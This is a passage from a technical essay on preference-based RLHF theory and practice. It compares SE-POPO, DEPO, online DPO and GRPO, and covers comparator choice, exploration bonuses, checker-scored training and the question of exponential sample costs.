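which shrinks as T grows. With that value, the proof's bound on insufficient optimism would grow as $T^{3/2}$, which is useless. Taking the reciprocal, so that α grows roughly as √T, gives the stated bound, so the theorem survives.

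### From win rate to reward

A small shortfall in win rate can hide a large shortfall in reward, as the earlier example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10 showed. The central lemma identifies when this can't happen. Let $y^\star$ be the best answer, $y$ the learner's answer and $y'$ the comparator's. If $y$ is at most one reward unit better than $y'$, then

$$r(y^\star) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^\star\succ y') - P(y\succ y')\big].$$

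The proof compares how often the best answer and the learner's answer beat the comparator's answer, $y'$. If the learner's answer is at most one unit better than $y'$, it wins at most 73% of the time. If the best answer wins more than 80% of the time, the two win rates then differ by at least 5 percentage points. They also differ by at least 5 points if the learner's answer wins less than 45% of the time, because the best answer wins at least half. A gap of this size is enough for the inequality, because no reward shortfall can exceed R_max.

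In the remaining case, both answers have rewards between 0.5 units below the comparator's and 1.5 units above it. The sigmoid's slope is at least 0.149 throughout that range, so a difference in reward produces a clear difference in win rate.

The lemma doesn't apply when the learner's answer is more than one unit better than the comparator's. But in that case the learner has already made progress, and the outer loop can use its answer as the next comparator. In any run, a learner with low preference regret must usually be close to the best answer or more than one unit better than its comparator.

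### The climb when R_max is 6

With a reward range of 6, the starting model's answers may be up to 6 units worse than the best ones. SE-POPO runs POPO six times. The first five runs each raise the comparator's reward by about one unit, and the last run trains against a comparator that is usually within one unit of the best answer.

| Run | Comparator's largest shortfall | Best answer's win rate | Win-rate cost of gaining only one unit | Output's largest shortfall |
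|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% | 26.6 points | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% | 26.2 points | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 98.2% | 25.1 points | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 95.3% | 22.2 points | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 73.1% | none, since one unit reaches the best answer | ε on average |

In the first five runs, an output that gains less than one unit from the largest shortfall loses at least 15 points of win rate, a loss POPO can detect without precisely measuring any reward gap of 6.

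The shortfalls in the table hold with high probability, but not for every answer. If POPO's average shortfall in win rate is half a point, at most 1.9% of answers can miss the target in the first run (0.5 divided by 26.6) and at most 3.3% in the fifth. The limits for all five runs add up to 11%. With an average shortfall of 5 points, they would add up to 114% and so guarantee nothing.

One unit per run is also a pessimistic estimate. Suppose the learner always ends a run with a win rate exactly 5 percentage points below the best possible. Against a comparator 6 units below the best answer, it wins 94.8% of the time, so it ends the run 2.9 units above the comparator and 3.1 below the best. If each run's result becomes the next comparator, the second run ends 0.83 units below the best and the third 0.23.

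Reaching the same quality against the original comparator would require a win rate within 0.06 percentage points of the best possible. If the error in win rate shrinks as 1/√T, this would take about 6,300 times as many comparisons as a single 5-point run, or about 2,100 times as many as all three runs combined. Changing the comparator saves comparisons because each run only needs to get within 5 points of the best possible win rate.

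### Where the seventh power comes from

The lemma contributes one factor of R_max when it converts win rate into reward. The failures accumulate over about R_max runs, which contributes another. A prompt on which the climb fails can cost as much as R_max in reward, which contributes a third. Ignoring the KL term, the final policy's shortfall is therefore of order

$$R_{\max}^3\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(T/d)\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

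Setting this to ε and solving for T squares the cube, so each run needs a number of comparisons of order $dR_{\max}^6/\varepsilon^2$. There are R_max runs, and the total, ignoring constants and some logarithms, is

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Doubling the reward range from 6 to 12 multiplies this by 128. It multiplies XPO's factor $e^{4R_{\max}}$ by about 26 billion.

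The bound is still too large to be a realistic labelling budget. For R_max = 6, d = 100, ε = 0.1, 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 28 billion comparisons, not counting its constants.

The exponent 7 comes from the February 2025 preprint, which Chen and colleagues revised that September. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also claims a polynomial rate but gives no exponent. The preprint's guarantee assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is well bounded. An appendix replaces the linear assumption with a more general measure of complexity, and $d$ then stands for that measure.

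$C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ depends on the starting model's coverage. If the starting model writes a best answer with probability $p$, $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ can be as low as log(1/p), so making that answer a hundred times rarer raises that minimum by only 4.6. In theory, then, optimism handles rare answers and the moving comparator handles saturation.

### The loop that the experiments ran

The practical version of SE-POPO is much closer to iterative DPO than the theorem suggests. It runs three large rounds, and the latest model generates both answers in each. Each round continues training from the previous weights instead of restarting from the initial model, and also updates the reference policy.

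The comparator thus improves every round, as it also does in ordinary iterative DPO. SE-POPO differs from that baseline only in its simplified bonus. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.1 in the first round, 0.05 in the second and 0 in the third, so the last update is plain DPO. XPO ran in the same loop with its own bonus, set to 0.001, 0.0005 and 0. At β = 0.1, SE-POPO's initial force on an answer is 0.0025 in the first round, or 2.5 times XPO's.

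Comparing SE-POPO with DPO therefore tests the bonus, not the outer loop. The evidence for using a better comparator comes from the separate test described earlier, in which plain DPO was trained on pairs with and without answers from the starting model.

### Other ways to choose the opponent

Chen and colleagues argue that drawing the second answer from the starting model, or from another policy distinct from the current one, is bound to perform poorly. Their argument supports only part of this, because a large reward gap makes comparisons uninformative, but a distinct policy can be as strong as the learner. SE-POPO itself uses a distinct policy as its comparator.

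One of the papers they criticise, *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* by Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), analyses DPO with exact gradients, as if the learner knew every win probability. Shi and colleagues prove that sampling answers uniformly gives linear convergence, where each step removes a fixed fraction of the error. Their own sampler gives quadratic convergence, where each step roughly squares a small error.

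In its idealised form, that sampler draws a pair more often when the sigmoid is flatter at the pair's reward gap. The extra draws cancel the effect of the small slope, so near-certain preferences no longer slow the updates. The sampler would draw a pair with a reward gap of 10 about 5,500 times as often as an evenly matched pair.

With exact gradients, this requires no extra comparisons because there is no label noise. With real labels, it requires thousands of extra comparisons for each lopsided pair, which is the exponential sample requirement that Chen and colleagues want to avoid. The two results are compatible because Shi and colleagues show how to weight pairs when information is complete, while SE-POPO is designed to avoid needing precise estimates of large gaps.

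| Source of the second answer | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Stable, varied opponent | The learner soon wins almost every time |
| Current model | Answers of similar quality | Both may miss the same good answer |
| Random earlier policy | Mix of easy and hard opponents | Many pairs still come from weak policies |
| Policy chosen for uncertainty | Targets what the learner doesn't know | Expensive to compute |
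| Output of the previous POPO run | Strong, and fixed during each run | Several full runs |

### Adding uncertainty from past comparisons

SE-POPO's bonus depends on the policy's estimated win rate, but not on how much evidence supports that estimate. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind SELM, try to correct this with data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation, or DEPO (2026). They add a radius $b_t$ inside POPO's sigmoid:

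$$G_{\mathrm{DEPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} + b_t(y,y')\Big)\Big].$$

The radius is meant to cover the possible error in the estimated reward gap, so the whole expression is an optimistic win rate. Let ψ be the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. The radius is

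$$b_t = w_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top.$$

The matrix $V_t$ records which directions past comparisons have covered. With λ = 1, the square root is 1 for a pair whose feature difference has length 1 and lies in an untested direction. After 99 comparisons with that same difference, it falls to 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues compute an answer's features by averaging a frozen language model's last-layer activations over the answer's tokens and projecting the result to 512 dimensions. The comparator is a recent copy of the learner, refreshed at fixed intervals, but by default their experiments draw both answers from the current model.

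The width $w_t$ is inversely proportional to the sigmoid's smallest slope, so it contains a factor that grows like $e^S$, where S is the largest reward gap allowed. At S = 10, this factor is about 22,000. Even if everything else in the width were 1, the radius would stay above 5 until about 19 million comparisons had covered a direction. Until then, all pairs with an estimated gap near zero would have an optimistic win rate above 99%, so the theoretical bonus would be almost useless for choosing between them.

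The same factor reaches the guarantee. Without further assumptions, Zhang and colleagues bound preference regret by

$$\sqrt T\,\log\frac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta} + e^{O(S)}\,d\sqrt T,$$

ignoring other logarithms. POPO's bound on the same kind of regret has no such exponential. The papers start from different assumptions, since DEPO takes rewards to be linear in the features and POPO takes win probabilities to be linear. DEPO's radius measures uncertainty about reward, so its proof has to pay for the conversion that POPO avoids.

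DEPO's main theoretical claim is an improved bound when the comparisons are diverse, meaning that in each round their average squared component along every direction in feature space is at least γ. The $d\sqrt T$ term then becomes $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, plus a term that doesn't grow with T.

But this can't improve the bound by more than logarithmic factors. The feature differences have length at most 1, so their average squared components sum to at most 1 across all $d$ directions. Therefore γ is at most 1/d, and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$. With 512 features, γ is at most about 0.002, and any smaller value makes the new bound worse than the old one.

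### The sign of DEPO's practical bonus

DEPO also drops the fresh answer to save computation. Removing it from $G_{\mathrm{DEPO}}$ should leave a minus sign in front of the comparator's term, as in SE-POPO. The printed training objective has a plus sign:

$$\alpha\sum_s \sigma\Big(+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'_s)} + b_t(y_s,y'_s)\Big).$$

As printed, maximising DEPO's practical bonus makes the comparator's past answers more likely, whereas SE-POPO's bonus makes them less likely. The printed bonus therefore works against DEPO's derivation and resembles the supervised terms that keep a model close to known answers. This may be a misprint that isn't in the code.

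Correcting the sign wouldn't restore the method's main idea. In the full bonus, the policy can raise its score by moving towards answers with a large radius. In the simplified bonus, the answers are fixed and the radius comes from a frozen model, so training can't change it. The radius only changes the slope of the sigmoid, and therefore how strongly training pushes on each answer.

That effect is tiny, and at first it works in the wrong direction. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so while the policy still equals the reference policy, a larger radius weakens the push. Zhang and colleagues scale the radius to about 0.02 for a typical past pair, which reduces the slope by 0.01%. For a pair ten times as uncertain, the reduction is 1%. If the code follows the printed formula here, uncertainty can hardly explain why DEPO's results differ from those of other methods.

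### When answers are only right or wrong

The case for an improving comparator largely disappears in the task where every right answer earns a reward of R and every wrong one earns 0. Giving a wrong answer instead of a right one lowers the win probability by σ(R) − ½, whatever the comparator's answer is. The probability falls from σ(R) to ½ if the comparator's answer is wrong, and from ½ to 1 − σ(R) if the comparator's answer is right.

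The reward shortfall is therefore exactly the win-rate shortfall times $R/(\sigma(R)-\tfrac12)$, or about 2R when R is large. With R = 10, a policy whose win rate is one percentage point below the best possible gives wrong answers about 2% of the time and has a reward shortfall of 0.2. A single POPO run against the starting model would be enough, instead of R_max successive runs, because the reward has no intermediate levels.

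A weak comparator can even produce more useful-looking pairs. Suppose training has raised the pass rate to $p$ = 0.9, while the comparator is still the starting model with a pass rate of $q$ = 0.02. The share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer is now

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = 0.882 + 0.002 = 88.4\%,$$

compared with 18% if the current model supplies both answers.

| Outcome at a pass rate of 90% | Both answers from the current model | Second answer from the starting model |
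|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 88.4% |
| Both right | 81% | 1.8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 9.8% |
| The current model's wrong answer loses to a right one | 18% | 0.2% |

The last row complicates the comparison because in almost all the mixed pairs against the starting model, the current model's answer is right and the starting model's is wrong. These pairs are useful if the current model still makes the same mistake. On the divisor question, if both models sometimes answer 20, then each time the starting model's 20 loses, the current model also learns to avoid that answer.

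If the current model's remaining errors are new ones, self-sampling is better than using the starting model as the comparator, even though it produces a fifth as many pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. With the starting model, only 0.2% of pairs would directly penalise the new errors, compared with 18% under self-sampling. Another 9.8% would pair a new error with an old one, and the judge would choose between them at random.

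Self-sampling produces fewer mixed pairs, with one correct and one incorrect answer, as accuracy rises. At a pass rate of 99%, only 2% of its pairs are mixed, compared with 97% when the second answer comes from the starting model. A sensible compromise would draw the second answer from the current model on some prompts and from an older one on others.

The simplified bonus also becomes less suitable as the comparator improves, because more of the answers the bonus discourages are correct. XPO has the same problem when its starting model is already accurate, but SE-POPO has it whenever training succeeds.

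At very low pass rates, changing the comparator does little by itself. If the learner has never found a right answer, neither has a comparator built from its earlier policies, so every pair contains two wrong answers. The learner then has to find a right answer using the exploration bonus before the comparator can improve. An outside comparator that can already produce the right answer would fix this at once, but the learner would be copying a better model's answers instead of exploring.

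### When the comparator's quality matters

An improving comparator is most useful when correct answers differ in quality and the learner can already produce some of the better ones. In the example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, always writing the good answer instead of the best one lowers the win rate by 0.0003 against the poor comparator. Once the comparator writes the good answer, the same choice lowers the win rate by 0.38, about 1,300 times as much, and the learner can measure that difference from a handful of labels.

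Some checkable tasks have this structure. In a coding test, Zhang and colleagues prefer the program that passes more test cases and break ties by counting compilation and runtime errors. These labels are deterministic, so the Bradley-Terry slope doesn't describe them exactly, but the choice of opponent matters for the same reason. A program that passes nine of ten tests and one that passes all ten both beat a program that passes none, but comparing the two directly shows which is better.

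## The view that checkable answers should be scored, not compared

In coding, Zhang and colleagues convert test results, which already grade each program, into a label for the better one. An obvious objection is that the grades contain more information than the label. If a program or an answer key can grade each answer separately, the trainer can use the grade as the reward, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer then doesn't need a judge to compare answers, or the Bradley-Terry sigmoid to infer a hidden reward from those comparisons.

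Scoring removes saturation between right and wrong answers. The developer sets the reward gap between them to 1, so checking each answer once gives the gap exactly, without thousands of comparisons. Scoring also reduces noise. When both answers in a pair are wrong, a judge still has to prefer one, but a checker marks both wrong and the trainer can drop the pair.

Scoring answers also makes the KL penalty work again, whereas in DPO the penalty loses its effect when the judge never errs. With a 0/1 reward, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the starting model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy would solve it 69% of the time.

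DPO itself can use scores. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a version of online DPO that fits the implied reward gap to the observed one by least squares:

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)} - (r_1 - r_2)\Big)^2.$$

If the first answer is right and the second is wrong, the target for the implied gap is 1, and training stops widening the gap once it reaches that value. If both are wrong, the target is 0, which the starting model already meets. The model learns nothing about the right answer from such a pair, so discovering that answer remains a problem.

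### How GRPO uses a group of scored answers

The usual way to train on checked answers is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of $n$ answers, and a checker scores them. The trainer then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

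GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it estimates how to change the model to increase its average reward. Each training step raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A KL penalty limits drift from the starting model.

For a group of eight, the advantages are as follows.

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
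|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no more signal than a pair of answers that are both wrong or both right. Sampling more answers raises the chance of finding a right one at most in proportion to the number sampled. If the model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 512 has a 5% chance of containing a right answer, and a 50% chance would take a group of about 6,900.

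Scoring also doesn't remove every flat curve. If a single parameter θ controls the log-odds of a right answer, the pass rate is p = σ(θ) and its slope is p(1 − p), the same function that makes near-certain comparisons uninformative. At a pass rate of 50% the slope is 0.25, and at 0.01% it is 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces this difference to a factor of 50 in very large groups. The curve is flat where the learner almost never or almost always succeeds, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model it is flat where the judge is certain, even if the learner writes good answers all the time.

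### Pairs built from checked answers

Before GRPO became common, researchers used checkers to label pairs for DPO. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama-2-70b-chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem. A solution counted as right if its final answer exactly matched the known one, and wrong otherwise. Training used 10 pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The loss was DPO plus a supervised term that raises the probability of the right solution.

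| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Imitating the model's own right solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO without the supervised term, one round | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| DPO with the supervised term, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| DPO with the supervised term, last round | 81.6% | 20.8% | 86.7% |

MATH contains competition problems, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. The gains on GSM8K shrank with each round, with scores of 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. Fresh answers helped more than extra pairs, since a second round raised the score to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%.

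The experiment doesn't show that the model discovered answers to problems it could not solve. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the set of right answers for every problem, because the model sometimes found no right answer itself. On ARC-Challenge, which has no such solutions, they left out questions the model never answered correctly.

They also ran short of wrong answers. The ARC-Challenge runs produced about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model had stopped making mistakes on many questions. On GSM8K, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the later rounds, hoping to get enough errors for training.

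The supervised term accounts for 11 points on GSM8K in the first round. Without it, the log-probability of right solutions fell during training, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. But a later paper, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, reports that adding the term made an iterative method worse, and attributes this to the model's distribution collapsing further. The results probably differ because the term helps only when right solutions would otherwise lose probability, which depends on the model and the training schedule. Pang and colleagues tested DPO without the term for only a single round of up to 5,000 steps on fixed pairs, not over several rounds.

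*Building Math Agents* also provides evidence about the choice of sampler. Its best 7-billion-parameter model, trained from Gemma-1.1-it-7B on answers from a mixture of sampling policies, scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH. Drawing every answer from the current model gave 83.1% and 49.5%. Reducing the number of samples per prompt from 30 to 12 changed the scores very little, but reducing it to 6 lowered both scores by about two points.

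### DPO and GRPO on the same maths problems

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two losses by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a large collection of maths problems, using a checker that recognises equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 0.5. For DPO, they picked one right and one wrong answer at random from the current batch of samples. They also varied how often the model generating the answers received the latest weights: every training step (online), every 10 or 100 steps (semi-online), or never (offline).

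| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Each figure is the average accuracy of 50 sampled answers per problem, so it estimates pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right. The standard errors are a little over one percentage point on Math500 and about five on AMC23. The four methods that refresh their answers are practically tied on these tests, and all four beat offline DPO.

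This tie suggests that the form of the loss matters little once a checker has sorted the answers. It doesn't show that comparisons are as informative as scores, because both methods got their information from the same checker, and in every DPO pair the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. The result does undercut the claim that checkable tasks need GRPO. DPO also trains on only two answers per prompt, which takes less memory.

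To get more from each group of answers, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every right answer with every wrong one, but this made no substantial difference. Neither did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, and GRPO groups larger than eight brought no improvement. They also found no benefit from the supervised term that Pang and colleagues relied on, and noted that right answers lost little probability in their own runs.

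Both methods skip uniform groups, and Lanchantin and colleagues report that roughly half of the NuminaMath prompts in each batch yielded no usable pair. The model relies on randomness in its next-token choices to find new answers, but they measured a sharp fall in that randomness during training under every online and semi-online method. Adding a term to keep the model more random did not reliably prevent this.

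### What exploration can do when right answers are rare

If the starting model rarely writes a correct answer, a learner can reduce either the number of checks or the number of samples. Foster and colleagues count checks and samples separately. They use C for the coverage ratio described earlier, computed only for the best policy. In the example with a pass rate of 0.01% and β = 0.1, C is about 6,900.

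In their analysis, online DPO with passive exploration needs a number of checks of at least the order of

$$\min\big\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\}$$

in the worst case. The exponential resembles the one in the preference bounds but has a different source. The learner sees numerical rewards here, so no sigmoid is involved. The term is the KL penalty's limit on how far the best policy can raise an answer's probability, which also caps C.

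Active exploration can remove the dependence on C from the number of checks, but not from the number of samples. In the proof, there is one good answer, unknown to the learner, that the starting model almost never writes. The learner can sample from the starting model, or from any policy in a family that reweights it using $d$ features of each answer. To find the good answer, it can draw about C answers from the starting model, or search for a policy that favours the good answer, which takes exponentially long when $d$ is large. The only other option is to check a constant fraction of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text.

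Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit:

1. Sample many pairs of answers from the starting model, and check a pair only if its features differ in a direction that earlier checked pairs have not covered.
2. Fit a reward estimate to all the checked pairs by least squares.
3. Draw answers from the starting model and keep each one with a probability that grows with its estimated reward, ignoring estimates in directions that the first step did not cover.
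4. Check the answer it keeps and one fresh answer from the starting model, add the pair to the data, and return to the second step.

Up to constants and logarithms, for ε no larger than β, the number of checks is

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2 d^2}{\beta\varepsilon},$$

which doesn't contain C. The number of samples is proportional to C and to the square of the number of checks. With d = 100, a reward range of 1 and β = ε = 0.1, the formulas give a million checks and about 7 × 10¹⁷ samples, so they are not realistic budgets. The finished policy is expensive as well, because it works by filtering the starting model's answers. Producing a single answer can take about C samples.

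The result is less useful for ordinary maths problems. Comparing a final answer with a key takes almost no compute, while generating a long solution takes a lot, so it isn't worth generating more samples to save checks. It can be worth it when each check needs an expert, a slow proof checker or a laboratory.

Another theorem covers methods that explore by changing the training loss, including XPO. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if it draws every answer it checks directly from a policy in the family. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no proper algorithm can keep both the number of checks and the running time polynomial, even if the running time is allowed to grow with $e^{1/\beta}$. XPO needs few checks in theory, but the theorem implies that no fast procedure can find the policies it requires for every problem of this kind. SpannerSampling avoids this limit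 because it filters answers after sampling them. The theorem is a worst-case result for models with fixed features, so it doesn't establish that gradient descent on a real language model will fail.

Exploring one step at a time could help much more. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, and the starting model takes the right one half the time at each step. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts, so C is about a million, but the ratio for a single step is 2. Foster and colleagues prove that if a learner can restart from partial solutions, the work it needs may depend on the single-step ratio instead of C. Their proof assumes that the best policy has a simple form at every step, and they regard the result as a proof of concept.

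### Rewarding new final answers

A shared model could in principle carry what it learns from easy questions to hard ones. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a loss of variety in its answers to easy questions can also spread to hard ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO, sampled the same number of attempts from the starting models, and counted how many training questions were solved at least once. The GRPO runs had solved more questions early on, but fewer by the end.

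GRPO gets no signal from a question when all the sampled answers are wrong, so training on such questions can't explain the loss. Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned to concentrate on one answer for the questions it had solved, and that this carried over to the unsolved ones. As evidence, they show that under GRPO the model produced fewer distinct final answers to unsolved questions than the starting model did.

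Their remedy applies a count bonus like COPO's to final answers, which recur often enough to count exactly. The starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\Big\}.$$

When every answer in a group is wrong, the GRPO advantages are all zero, but the bonuses differ, so they still encourage the model to try other answers. On the earlier divisor question, a model that kept answering 20 would receive a smaller and smaller bonus.

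Such a bonus could reward wild guessing. On an AIME question, a model that gave a different number each time would eventually give the right one without solving the problem. To discourage this, Song and colleagues train the model only on the reasoning that precedes the final answer, not on the answer itself.

The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it sends the model back to answers already known to be wrong. A count-based bonus makes sense when rewards are noisy and each visit improves the estimate, but an answer key shows whether an answer is right on the first visit. Subtracting a constant of 0.5 from the bonus partly fixes this by discouraging any answer the model has given more than four times. Another version penalises repeated answers within the same batch to make the finished model's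 answers more varied.

Researchers measure variety with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. It can change very differently from pass@1. If training reduces a question's pass rate from 1% to 0.1%, its pass@1 falls by 0.9 percentage points, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%.

Song and colleagues measured pass@k for k from 1 to 32 on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, and AMC23, averaging over three training runs. The version with the subtracted constant and the version with the batch penalty beat GRPO at nearly every k, early and late in training. The exception was the Qwen model with the subtracted constant, which had a lower pass@1 early on. The comparison at the end of training somewhat overstates the bonuses' benefit, because the Llama model trained with GRPO had become worse overall than its earlier checkpoint.

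### Rewarding unfamiliar reasoning

Counting final answers fails when a task has too many possible outcomes, as with programs. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with the kind of features that DEPO later borrowed: a vector $h_i$ that averages the model's internal activations over an answer. They add a bonus to the checker's 0/1 score:

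$$r_i + c\, h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the group and c sets the strength of the bonus. If seven answers have nearly the same vector and the eighth points in a different direction, the seven get a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth gets nearly 1, provided λ is small. When all eight are wrong, GRPO then favours the unusual one.

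Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of maths problems. Compared with the starting model, ordinary GRPO raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k. The bonus removed that decline but slightly reduced some scores when k was small. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus needed 80 samples to match the score that the GRPO model reached with 256. Across the three benchmarks, it matched GRPO's pass@256 with 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples. Its answers were also less probable under the starting model, which suggests that it was doing more than repeating familiar solutions.

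AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. A rival method that gives extra reward to correct answers that the model was unlikely to give was slightly better on this test at pass@k for k below 64. A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 256 answers is correct. For a student who asks once, the relevant measure is pass@1, where this bonus has no clear advantage.

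Novelty is also a poor guide when the model has little understanding of the task. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues sampled thousands of answers per question and used the same measure to choose which ones to check. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used checks more than 50% more efficiently on four of the benchmarks, but the half-billion-parameter version gained nothing or got worse. The method also failed on answers sampled at high temperature, probably because incoherent text looks novel.

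The method saved the most checks on proteins. Choosing among 2,048 generated sequences, it found a plausible one after 6.7 checks on average, compared with 240 for random choice. These checks used structure-prediction software, whereas a real check would require laboratory work. The trade in Foster and colleagues' theory makes sense for this kind of task, where samples are plentiful and checks are expensive.

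### Where comparisons are still needed

A 0/1 score treats all right answers alike. On the divisor question, a clear solution and a bare "24" both score 1, so a group containing only such answers gives GRPO no training signal. Once a model is usually right, only a comparison or a finer score can detect the differences that remain.

Scoring only the final answer can also reward a model that was right by luck or for the wrong reason, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Checking every step would catch more of these cases, but it needs much more annotation and is often not robust, so most research still checks results. Pang and colleagues faced this problem on ARC-Challenge, where a random guess is right about a quarter of the time. Training still improved the scores, though they count only final answers.

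Many mathematical tasks don't have a final answer to match. Lanchantin and colleagues removed problems that ask for a proof, because matching final answers can't verify one. They also removed multiple-choice questions, since a model can pick an option without giving useful reasoning. The checker in their experiment is nearly perfect partly because of this selection. A formal proof checker could score proofs written in its language, but Foster and colleagues note that running one can be expensive. Explanations written for students have no such checker.

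For these tasks, developers usually rely on human preferences or on a reward model trained to reproduce them. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained the Llama model on chat prompts, using a reward model to choose the best and worst answers. Chat training alone raised its score on the ArenaHard chat benchmark from 27.8 to 50.4 but lowered its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together gave 57.1 on ArenaHard and 57.3% on Math500, so one model can learn from both kinds of feedback. The decline after chat training does not prove that comparisons are bad for maths, because that run included few prompts chosen for maths and did not use a checker.

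The two kinds of feedback can also be combined on a single question. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, if the answer with reward 0 is wrong and the other two are right, a checker can separate it from them. The judge then compares only the two right answers, whose rewards differ by 2 rather than by 8 or 10. Checking first removes the comparisons that saturate and keeps the ones a judge can usefully make, provided the model has found some right answers to compare.

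## Whether the exponential cost is unavoidable

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that all existing online RLHF algorithms need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the reward scale, but in their introduction they write that all known bounds on that number grow exponentially. Those are upper bounds, which guarantee that an algorithm needs no more than a certain number of samples. An algorithm may need far fewer samples than its best proven upper bound. To show that it needs exponentially many, someone has to prove an exponential lower bound on the number of samples it needs.

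The preprint argues that the exponential is a real limitation and not a product of weak analysis. It supports this with the flat slope of the sigmoid and an experiment with two samplers, but it does not prove a lower bound for any earlier method.

### A comparator stuck on a poor answer

A short calculation gives an exponential lower bound for some methods. Suppose the comparator always writes a poor answer with reward 0. Of two other answers, a and b, one has reward R and the other R − 2. The learner has to find out which is better, but every label compares a or b with the poor answer.

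The better answer loses to the poor one with probability of about $e^{-R}$. The other loses with probability of about $e^{2-R}$, which is 7.4 times as often but still rare. How well a label separates the two possibilities depends on the KL divergence between its distributions under each of them. For large R, this is at most

$$D \approx 2e^{2-R} - \big(e^{2-R} - e^{-R}\big) = (e^2+1)\,e^{-R} \approx 8.4\,e^{-R}.$$

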